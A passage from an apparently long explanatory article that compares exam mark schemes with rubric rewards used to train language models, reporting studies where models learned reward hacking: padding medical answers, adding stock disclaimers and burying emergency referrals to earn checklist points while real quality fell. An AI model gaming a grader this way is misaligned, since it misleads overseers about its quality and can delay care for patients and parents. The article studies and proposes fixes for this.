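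Exam boards can overlook the other two kinds because candidates limit them on their own. A sentence about vaccinations uses up time and answer lines that the candidate needs elsewhere. A model answers each training prompt separately, so a long answer to one takes nothing from the next. Its only hard limit is the output budget, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it may produce. Mahmoud and colleagues set this at 2,000 tokens, roughly 1,500 words of English, which is far more than most parents would want to read about a fever. Parents have to search through the padding for the sentence about when to go to hospital.

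### How examiners mark answers of open length

When a question sets no fixed number of responses, exam boards often don't count them. For some extended chemistry answers, AQA uses levels of response. The mark scheme describes three levels of chemistry content, and the examiner starts at the lowest and moves up until a description matches the answer. If parts of the answer fit different levels, the examiner chooses the best overall fit. The examiner then gives the higher or lower mark within that level, depending on how well the student communicates.

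The mark scheme also lists some relevant chemistry, but only as a guide. Examiners must credit valid points that are missing from it, and a student may reach the top level without covering everything on it. An extra fact therefore earns nothing unless it improves the whole answer. For other extended answers, AQA warns that a bulleted list may not get full marks if the points have no logical flow. This deters shotgun answers more directly than anything in the list rule, because an answer can lose marks when its facts are correct but disconnected.

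Levels marking is more lenient about wrong material, however. AQA tells examiners to look at overall quality and not to "pick holes" in small parts of the answer that are weaker than the rest. That seems fair to a student, but in medical advice the small weak part might be the dose. Levels marking also depends on examiners agreeing about what each level looks like. AQA has them mark at least ten training answers per item, and a team leader reviews their marking of further answers before they can start.

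For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a grader that reads the whole answer and gives one overall score. Padding that doesn't raise the score then has no effect on the answer's advantage. But a coarse scale produces more groups in which every answer gets the same score, and those groups provide no training signal.

### Key-feature cases

Written simulations of patient care, used in medical exams, are an even closer parallel. Candidates choose as many questions, tests and treatments as they like from a list. *Scoring and Response Style on Written Simulation Problems* (Alwood and Scheuneman, 1982) compared eight ways of scoring these exams, looking partly at whether they favored candidates who tend to select many options. The scores were generally adequate when a problem had a balance of positive and negative options. As the balance worsened, several methods became unsatisfactory,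 including some that experts commonly recommended.

The Medical Council of Canada used simulations of this type, called patient management problems, in its qualifying exam until 1992. It then replaced them with key-feature cases, which test only the steps that matter most or that candidates are most likely to get wrong. According to the council's manual for question writers, *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012), new writers find it especially hard to stop "testing thoroughness". For a patient with knee pain, the scoring key might give credit only for considering septic arthritis, a joint infection that new doctors often miss. Other plausible diagnoses would earn nothing, because points for them would outweigh the credit for septic arthritis.

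The council mainly wanted reliability. A doctor's performance on one case predicts little about their performance on the next, so an exam needs many cases, and about 32 short ones fit into the time that 10 patient management problems took. But giving credit for fewer things also reduces the reward for listing everything.

The manual's first worked example describes a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant and has had painless, bright red bleeding for two hours. The case has four key features, worth one point each, and the case score is their average. The first question asks for only one diagnosis, the leading one. Naming placenta previa, a placenta lying low in the womb, earns the point, but listing more than one diagnosis earns zero.

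The second question lists 16 possible steps, with the instruction to select as many as are appropriate. It carries the other three points, for ordering a pelvic ultrasound, not sending the woman home, and avoiding a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding. A candidate who chooses more than six steps scores zero on all three. The table shows the scores under this key for five candidates who all named placenta previa.

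| Steps selected | Avoided pelvic examination | Did not send her home | Ordered pelvic ultrasound | Case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic ultrasound, blood count, cross-match, intravenous line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same four and two clotting tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same six and a syphilis test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pelvic ultrasound and pelvic examination | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
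| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The limit of six penalizes extra items even when they are neutral or correct. The council deliberately includes some correct steps that earn no points, and these count toward the limit. But read literally, the key takes away three times as many points for a harmless seventh test as for an examination that might kill the patient. A candidate who selects nothing scores the same as one who orders the right scan and the dangerous examination, because two of the three points reward avoidance. The "pay for avoidance" formula has the same effect on blank answers.

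Two features of the exam make the limit workable. First, candidates choose from a numbered menu, so each selection is one item. The council recommends menus for questions about tests and the patient's history, partly because candidates can phrase free-text answers about history in many equivalent ways. Second, candidates don't know the limit, which appears only in the scoring key, so they have to judge for themselves how many selections are too many.

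A policy in training would soon learn to stop at the limit of six steps. If half the answers in a group select six steps, half select seven, and they are otherwise equally good, the six-step answers get an advantage of +1 and the seven-step answers get −1. But the reward doesn't favor four well-chosen steps over the same four plus two pointless ones. A limit is still needed when only the key features earn credit. Someone who lists 20 causes of knee pain will probably include septic arthritis, and with no limit gets the point. For a swollen calf, the council lets candidates list two diagnoses and gives them zero if they list a third.

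The Medical Council of Canada later decided to drop key-feature cases, for reasons unrelated to shotgun answers. In *Changes to the MCCQE Part I in 2025* (2023), it announced that it would remove the 38-case section from April 2025 to shorten the exam and improve the experience for candidates. The new exam has only multiple-choice questions, and according to the council's *Update from the MCC on upcoming activities* (2024), the appointment would fall from 9 hours to 6.5.

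### Checklists that reward thoroughness

Medical schools also test students in person, through objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs). Students move between stations and interview or examine actors playing patients, and someone often scores them on a checklist of things they should ask or do. Such a checklist is very similar to a rubric with positive criteria and additive scoring.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) challenged the assumption that better doctors score higher on such checklists. The likely explanation is that an experienced doctor can reach a diagnosis without asking every question on the list. A follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), looked for what experts do differently. The researchers recorded 14 students on clinical placements, 14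 trainee family doctors and 14 practicing family doctors as they interviewed two simulated patients. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the experienced doctors said. Only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that these patterns were too subtle to count. A longer checklist would therefore not have fixed the problem.

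The original claim rested mainly on two psychiatry stations, and it has not held up well elsewhere. In 2019, Wood and Pugh compared checklists with rating scales, on which examiners judge performance more broadly, at 27 stations for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station. Both rose equally at 13 stations, so checklists can evidently track expertise in many settings.

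The choice of checklist items seems to matter more. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) tested 155 final-year students on six cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians picked the items that help a doctor decide between competing diagnoses. Scores based only on these items had an internal consistency of 0.92, up from 0.80 for the full lists, and individual items better separated strong students from weak ones. Generalizability rose only slightly, from 0.504 to 0.533. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, so points for them add noise.

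The thoroughness items made these students' scores less informative even though the students had not spent thousands of attempts adapting to the checklist. Language models can exploit such items more fully because they write so much so quickly. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a 2026 critique by allenlimd, makes this case about a widely reported study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model scored 89% on a set of patient management cases and doctors scored 34%. One question offered 19 points across 22 items for investigating weight loss, with no deduction for unnecessary tests. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food.

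In a diagnostic test in the same study, a model got full credit if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in its list, and the prompt didn't limit the list's length. On 101 cases, its first suggestion was right 66.3% of the time, and its top ten included the right diagnosis 81.2% of the time. Another response proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. Graders rated it "helpful", one step below the top score. The critique doesn't show that the doctors would have won under a stricter rubric. The doctors' scores also came from an earlier study, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

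### What training on a rubric did to medical answers

The model in that study had not trained on the rubric that scored it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubrics and then checked whether its answers had improved. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. The prompts came with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that another team had generated automatically from reference answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt.

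Part of the paper concerns grader errors, but the second study examines what happens when the grader is mostly right. Its main results therefore come from a medical run with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on medical criteria 92.1% of the time. After training, the same three leading models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, they scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions and overall, and saw each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer.

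The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the judges chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it, while the reverse happened on 8.

| Rubric-free score, 1 to 7 | Untrained | Trained | Change |
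|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model improved only on completeness. Its overall quality fell with both graders, but less with the strong one. In the medical runs, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

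#### Where the points came from

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what the grader has to check. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Nearly half of all the weight was for specific assertions, such as stating why blood becomes diluted in pregnancy. Absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by being correct or by leaving something out, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group. One absence-based criterion is that the response "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

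During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met, weighted by points, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight, so their 14.9-point gain accounts for about 13.4 of the 13.5 percentage points by which the total score rose. The largest improvement was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add such a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without knowing anything about the patient.

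At the end of training, the incentive still favored meeting presence-based criteria. Meeting all the unmet ones would have added about 52 points out of 100 to the average score, compared with about 4 for all the unmet absence-based criteria.

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, or from roughly 350 words to nearly 1,000. Answers also contained more factual claims and more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training, because hard questions tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would have made pooled results misleading. When the model met more presence-based criteria on a prompt, it also tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation with the proportion of claims that were wrong was almost exactly zero.

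That last figure suggests the policy earned its presence-based points by making more claims of about the same reliability. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains one error on average and an answer with 28 contains nearly three. Someone who acts on the advice is worse off with three errors than with one, even though the error rate is the same.

#### How far the result goes

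The rubric-free judges' instructions favored this kind of conclusion. Their prompt defined factual correctness partly by the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score lower. It also required them to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions seem reasonable for medical advice, but they mean that the judges' lower ratings for shotgun answers were not independent of the prompt. Human experts had checked how well these models apply criteria, not whether their overall preferences match a doctor's.

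Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They trained only once per configuration, and they did not test the cause directly by comparing a model trained on the existing rubrics with one trained on rubrics that give more weight to absence-based criteria. They suggest reweighting criteria and adding targeted negative ones as next steps.

They also evaluated the same trained model on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, where presence-based criteria have 76.1% of the weight and absence-based ones 22.5%. Completeness rose by 0.84, conciseness fell by 1.38 and overall quality fell by 0.24. They say the weaker effects fit with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But those rubrics cannot explain these scores, because the model was trained on RubricHub and the judges did not use a rubric. The difference must come from the prompts or from how the model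 answers them. It is still unknown whether training on more balanced rubrics would prevent the padding.

### Adding criteria for unwanted content

These rubrics probably have this balance because someone writing one for the fever question can list what a good answer contains, but a good answer doesn't show what a bad one might contain. There may be one correct range for a dose of paracetamol and countless wrong numbers, and the same goes for every other fact. An answer can also mislead through emphasis, or bury good advice under true but irrelevant statements. A 16-option menu avoids this problem because the examiner writes every wrong answer that a candidate can choose.

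A targeted negative criterion works well when a mistake is serious and predictable. "Recommends aspirin", at −5, takes five points from the wrong example in the first table if the grader notices the mistake. For the Canadian exam, *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* advises question writers to try out a question in free-text form first and use candidates' wrong answers as menu options. A developer could likewise collect errors from the policy's answers and turn them into negative criteria, but would need to update the criteria as training changes the answers.

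Like the penalty for wrong answers, a negative criterion usually has no effect in group-relative training if every answer in the group triggers it. In exams, the council calls options that reduce a key feature's score to zero "killer" responses, and warns that too many of them make a question worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones. It reserves them mainly for harm that nobody else would catch, such as sending a patient home at night. By contrast, a specialist would cancel an unnecessary angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels) before it took place.

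A general criterion, such as "contains a medically incorrect statement", covers errors that nobody foresaw. But it usually gives a single yes or no, so it charges for the first error and lets the rest go free. Suppose this criterion is worth −5, the grader never misses an error, and each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. Adding a claim to an answer that has n claims already lowers the expected score by

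5 × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ,

because the penalty is new only if the first n claims were all correct. The first claim costs 0.10 points in expectation, the twenty-first 0.067 and the forty-first 0.045. If each claim has a 5% chance of meeting an otherwise unmet criterion worth 3 points, it gains 0.15 on average, more than it costs at any length. Padding therefore still pays, even with a perfect grader, and each extra claim costs less than the one before.

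The criteria "recommends aspirin" and "contains a medically incorrect statement" don't penalize neutral material or correct advice that nobody requested. A rubric can add "is overly verbose", one of the negative criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues use to explain the task to their graders. This criterion is also a single yes or no, so once the grader considers an answer verbose, the answer can keep growing without losing more points unless the reward also penalizes length itself.

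## How easy points make up for a missed decision

Even when a rubric penalizes a serious mistake, a model can make that mistake and earn the points back. For instance, the burn answer that recommended butter still scored 0.50 under subtract and clip because of its good advice.

### Deductions and gates

Further correct items can make up for a deduction, but not for a gate, which sets the total, or one part of it, to zero when a condition fails. *CARE* (2026), a method for revising the rubrics used in training, gates the whole answer. It multiplies the summed score by a series of checks, each worth 1 or 0, so one failed check makes the reward zero. With "does not recommend butter" as a check, the butter answer scores 0 no matter how much good advice it contains.

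Exams use both deductions and gates. AQA's list rule deducts marks, while its "Do not allow" answers and OCR's contradiction rule work as gates. But these gates affect only the marks for one question. Marks add up across the paper, so a candidate who gets the question on emergencies wrong can still pass by doing well on the others. That suits an exam, because the questions concern different patients and examiners want to know how much the candidate knows overall. A rubric's criteria all concern one answer to one person, so if a reply fails to say that a baby needs to go to hospital, covering fluids, clothing and vaccinations doesn't make up for it.

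The mistake may also be an omission, which often carries no deduction. On a rubric of 30 positive criteria worth one point each, an answer that meets every criterion except the one about going to hospital scores 29/30, or 0.97.

Additive scoring also gives the model little reason to work on the hard criterion. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i, and wᵢ its weight. If all weights are positive, the expected reward is

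Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Raising any pᵢ therefore increases the expected reward at a fixed rate, wᵢ/Σ wᵢ, however hard the criterion is to meet. Suppose that on the 30-point rubric the model makes the right decision about hospital 30% of the time and reminds parents about fluids 10% of the time. Getting the decision right 40% of the time takes better clinical judgment and adds 0.0033 to the expected reward. Including the reminder every time takes one sentence and adds 0.03, nine times as much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this argument about which changes earn more reward, and acknowledges that it doesn't prove training will produce them.

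### What additive training did to medical advice

To find out, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open-weight models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, on medical prompts from RubricHub. ByteDance's Doubao-mini graded the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results. The researchers ran each main method three times with different random seeds.

The researchers scored the models on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the additive score on the criteria written for each prompt. It uses the same kind of checklist that training rewards, and it is the score researchers usually publish. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of 34 criteria, written by practicing doctors and kept out of training. These criteria check whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

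After additive training, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers retrained the 4B model and tested it every 50 steps on 300 prompts, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

The 4B model's average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700, or roughly 2,000 words. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that prompt. One is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The other is that the answer should either ask for the missing details that determine whether the baby needs emergency care or give advice for each likely situation. In its answer to another prompt, the model first mentioned calling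 911 after 2,165 characters.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with doctors' labels almost as well as the doctors agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), though it does worse on complex responses. All the judges found that the medical answers got worse after training, but they differed widely on how much. DeepSeek found a 28.1-point fall in appropriateness, while Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader, found a fall of only 8.2 points. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answers in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 93.6%.

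### Editing answers before any training

Before training anything, the researchers also checked which changes to an answer raise its reward. They made one kind of edit at a time to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the average change in reward on a 100-point scale. A paraphrase that kept the meaning added 1.1 points, so changes of about a point mean little.

Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3. If these effects add together, an answer that drops its main advice and names one more item gains 6.4 points. Adding correct material that nobody requested raised the reward by 22.7 points. Naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4. Recommending a high-risk test that the patient didn't need raised it by 0.3, because no criterion forbade the test.

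### Grouping criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, keeps what the criteria ask for but changes how they turn into a score.

1. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. Every criterion goes into exactly one group.
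2. The same model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. The description ends with a failure clause, a condition such as "delays urgent care" under which the answer fails the group whatever else it contains.
3. Each group gets the summed weight of its criteria. Negative criteria count at their absolute value and become things the answer must not do.
4. During training, the grader gives one verdict per group. A group earns its full weight if all its requirements hold and its failure clause doesn't apply. Otherwise it earns nothing.
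5. The reward is the weight of the groups passed divided by the total weight.

One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected examination and tests (36), and communicating clearly (20). An answer that fails the first group but passes the other three still scores 174/233, or 0.75, because explaining causes has twice the weight of recognizing the emergency. The quality of the grouping also depends on the model that writes it. The first group's failure clause also covers omitting advice not to eat or drink, so an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital can lose all 59 points for omitting that advice.

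Within a group, the value of a criterion depends on the others. If the model meets each criterion independently, raising pᵢ pays at the rate

(weight of the group / total weight) × (product of the other pⱼ in the group).

Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old with a fever, and the rubric is a single group of three equally weighted criteria: seeking medical care that day, continuing to offer milk, and taking the baby's temperature correctly. The model includes the advice to seek care that day 30% of the time and each of the other two points 50% of the time.

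| | Additive scoring | All three must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward at the start | 0.43 | 0.075 |
| After the model learns always to include both reminders | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Further gain from making the right decision 40% of the time instead of 30% | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Both rules encourage the reminders. But when all three criteria must hold, the reminders alone cannot raise the expected reward above 0.30. Once the model always includes them, improving the decision raises the reward three times as much as it does under additive scoring. Before the model has learned to include them, the same improvement adds 0.025, slightly less than the 0.033 it adds under additive scoring.

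Edits to the untrained model's answers changed the reward roughly as this predicts. With the original criteria grouped word for word, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points instead of raising it by 7.3. Under the full ProRubric reward, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points, and including the needless test lowered it by 5.8. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2, probably because the untrained model's answers already failed many of the groups, which left little reward to lose.

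### What the controls show

After training with ProRubric, the 4B model scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, both higher than with additive training. The 8B model scored 45.8 for appropriateness, compared with 29.5 with additive training. The ProRubric model's answer about the feverish baby was half as long, at 5,277 characters, and met both criteria.

To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers trained the 4B model with a series of other rewards.

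| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
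| Original criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them is the cleanest test, because only the scoring changes. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that additive training lost. The failure clauses seem to add a little, but the results of individual runs overlap.

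Grouping doesn't need strict grading to work. In the partial-credit version, the grader gave each group a score from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail, and appropriateness was about the same. Putting every criterion into one group also made little difference to appropriateness, but it weakened the training signal because in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward.

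#### One score for the whole answer

The holistic score did as well as ProRubric in medicine without any grouping, and at 8B it scored slightly higher for appropriateness (47.6). The grader judged each answer as a whole, as in AQA's levels marking, and gave it a score from 1 to 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this method with summing and got the strongest results overall from the holistic score. They warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle, though sums make it easier to see where a score came from. GPT-4o-mini both graded the training and judged the results, so that comparison could partly reflect that model's grading tendencies.

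The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, compares two training rewards and finds that the higher-scoring one depends on whether the benchmark adjusts for answer length. After 200 training steps, the model rewarded with summed criterion scores reached 56.19 on HealthBench's hard subset, compared with 50.50 for the model rewarded with a holistic score. With the length adjustment, they scored 3.82 and 31.94 respectively. Training on the sum produced answers about twice as long, and they met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% under the holistic score. The developers chose the holistic score. They suggest that a holistic grader stops raising its score when meeting further criteria no longer changes its overall assessment, whereas a sum rises with each criterion met.

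A grader that gives an overall score may also mark an answer down for faults that aren't on the checklist, such as burying the main advice. Overall scoring can therefore change what the grader checks as well as how the points combine.

#### Length, weights and drift

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost as low, at 27.1. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still be part of the problem. But ProRubric's answers were longer than these and scored almost ten points higher, so length alone cannot explain the difference. When both models had the same 2,048-token limit, a judge that saw no rubric preferred ProRubric's answers to those from additive training in 83% of the medical pairs with a clear winner.

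Reweighting also failed. The researchers tripled the weight of the criteria tagged as critical, removed duplicate and formatting criteria, and turned recommendations for needless tests into penalties. Critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the list. If all the weights were initially equal, tripling theirs would raise their share of the positive weight to about 38%, leaving most of the reward for everything else. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that even equally weighted criteria can produce unequal gains, because when a grader gives numerical scores, the gap between meeting and missing a criterion can be wider for some criteria than others.

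A KL penalty penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior. The strongest penalty brought the additive model's appropriateness score back to 49.3, but mainly by stopping the model from learning much. With a moderate penalty, additive training stayed at 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage, while ProRubric reached 48.0 and 30.5, with answers averaging 4,900 characters. ProRubric kept nearly half of its coverage gain and lost only six points of appropriateness. At the strongest penalty, ProRubric's lead shrank to 4.3 points, short of the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as their test.

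The training data was not the cause either. When the researchers had the model imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, appropriateness rose from the untrained model's 54.1 to 66.3. Coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. But imitation made the model worse on tests without rubrics. Its score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric scored 65.1.

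### Where the method falls short

ProRubric recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, and the model trained with it still wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Points still add up across groups, so extra material can still raise the score. The rubric-free judges disagreed about whether training with ProRubric had improved the medical answers. DeepSeek preferred the trained model's answers in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80.2%. DeepSeek had also written ProRubric's groups, but appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model wrote them.

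The researchers repeated the comparison in science, dialogue and writing, with 200 prompts in each of the four domains. This time they judged appropriateness by four general criteria: whether the response answered the main request first, adapted to the user, left out unhelpful or repeated material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how the additive reward changed when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers.

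| Domain | Appropriateness after additive training | Appropriateness after ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In science, models gained nothing by naming an item, because the criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy. Models could still earn points by elaborating. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them, or scoring them holistically, recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten descriptions recovered 7.5. Changing how the scores were combined was therefore not enough, and the wording mattered too.

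The science result also depends on whether a reader minds the extra material. DeepSeek preferred the additively trained model's science answers in 262 of 300 blind comparisons because they were more complete, although almost none of them passed DeepSeek's separate check for redundancy. GPT-5.6-luna mostly preferred the untrained model's answers. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the research literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and additive training scored 62.9. Grouping can therefore lower scores when a user wants a long list.

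Writing is the hardest domain for the theory to explain. The additive reward strongly favored added substance, and adding it made the untrained model's answers more redundant in writing than in any other domain. Yet training improved appropriateness. The researchers suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but when they tested the two placements, the reward was about the same for both. They leave the improvement unexplained.

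### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to the rubrics, which list what an answer should contain but little of what it should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the points for separate criteria. In medicine, the test that grouped the criteria without changing their wording supports this second explanation, but grouping recovered only about a third of the loss.

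Another of its experiments supports the case for better rubrics. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With ordinary additive scoring, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 and coverage didn't fall. Adding this one missing criterion helped almost as much as regrouping the existing ones. Doing both worked better still. Appropriateness reached 43.1 when the criterion was added to ProRubric and 44.1 when it was added to the holistic score.

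The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same things as the doctors' criteria in the test. It was also crude. It carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, and DeepSeek judged 52.0% of the failures unwarranted in a sample of failing answers written before training. Still, it shows that an additive reward can improve when the rubric includes the right criterion. The two explanations are compatible, since a gate needs a criterion to act on, and without a gate the model can earn back the points a criterion deducts.

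### Credit that depends on an earlier step

In the fever example, requiring every criterion in a group to hold gives a score of 0 to an answer that tells the parent to seek medical care but omits the temperature advice. An answer with only the two reminders gets the same score. The rubric should give credit for the right decision on its own, and for the reminders only if the decision is right.

| Answer about the two-month-old | Additive | All three must hold | Reminders count only if the decision is right |
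|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision, no reminders | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Both reminders, no decision | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Right decision, one reminder | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies this kind of one-way gate to the whole answer. The reward is zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and additional criteria count only if the answer passes the gate.

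*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies dependencies between individual criteria. It uses "false credit propagation" for cases where a criterion adds or removes points even though the condition that would justify doing so is absent. In one of its examples, one criterion gives points for explaining that a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L is normal, and another for concluding that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause. If an answer states the conclusion without the explanation, an ordinary sum still awards the points for the conclusion. The same can happen with penalties, since a deduction for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy should apply only if the patient is pregnant.

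Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark these dependencies before training, and then reduces the credit for a criterion when its condition looks doubtful. For a criterion with one condition,

adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q)λ),

where p is the grader's probability that the answer meets the criterion, q is the probability that the condition holds, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. They set λ at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the condition decides whether the criterion applies at all. The potassium link is a strong prerequisite. If the grader is 90% sure that the answer states the conclusion but only 10% sure that it explains the normal level, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. If the grader is 40% sure of the explanation, the score is about 0.47, whereas a strict gate that treats the explanation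 as missing gives 0.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models on medical, writing and legal prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, strict gates scored 64.0 on average, worse than the ordinary sum at 66.4, while GEAR scored 72.6. Strict gates removed nearly all the unjustified credit but also much that was justified. In 300 cases labeled by people, they kept 23.1% of the credit that answers deserved on dependent criteria, while GEAR kept 64.8%. Writing the conditions into the criteria and then summing as usual gave about half of GEAR's improvement. However, the benchmark scores measure how well answers satisfy rubrics, so they don't show whether GEAR would prevent the fall in appropriateness that additive training caused.

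Strict gates do better when a program can check the condition. *H²R* (2026) trains a model on mathematics and gives it extra reward for its reasoning steps. Accuracy was 45.65% when only correct final answers could earn the extra reward, 41.30% with a softer gate, and 39.13% with no gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, likewise reports that a model stopped exploiting rewards for good behavior when those rewards were made to depend on correctness. It adds that a model learns nothing from a gate it almost never gets past.

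Whether a baby needs hospital care is harder to check than the answer to an arithmetic problem. Lv and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the training grader, and suggest that strict gates threw away valid credit because the grader's judgments were noisy. If the grader wrongly fails a response on one criterion, the response loses only that criterion's points when points are added up, but under a strict gate it also loses the points for everything that depends on that criterion.

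## Graders that credit wrong, vague or contradictory items

A student who answers "chlorine, bromine, oxygen" when asked to name halogens loses a mark only if the marker knows that oxygen isn't one. Every other exam penalty, and every negative criterion in a rubric, also depends on the grader noticing the error. Exam boards put a good deal of work into catching errors, and a developer who borrows their rules needs a grader that also catches them.

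### How well human markers agree

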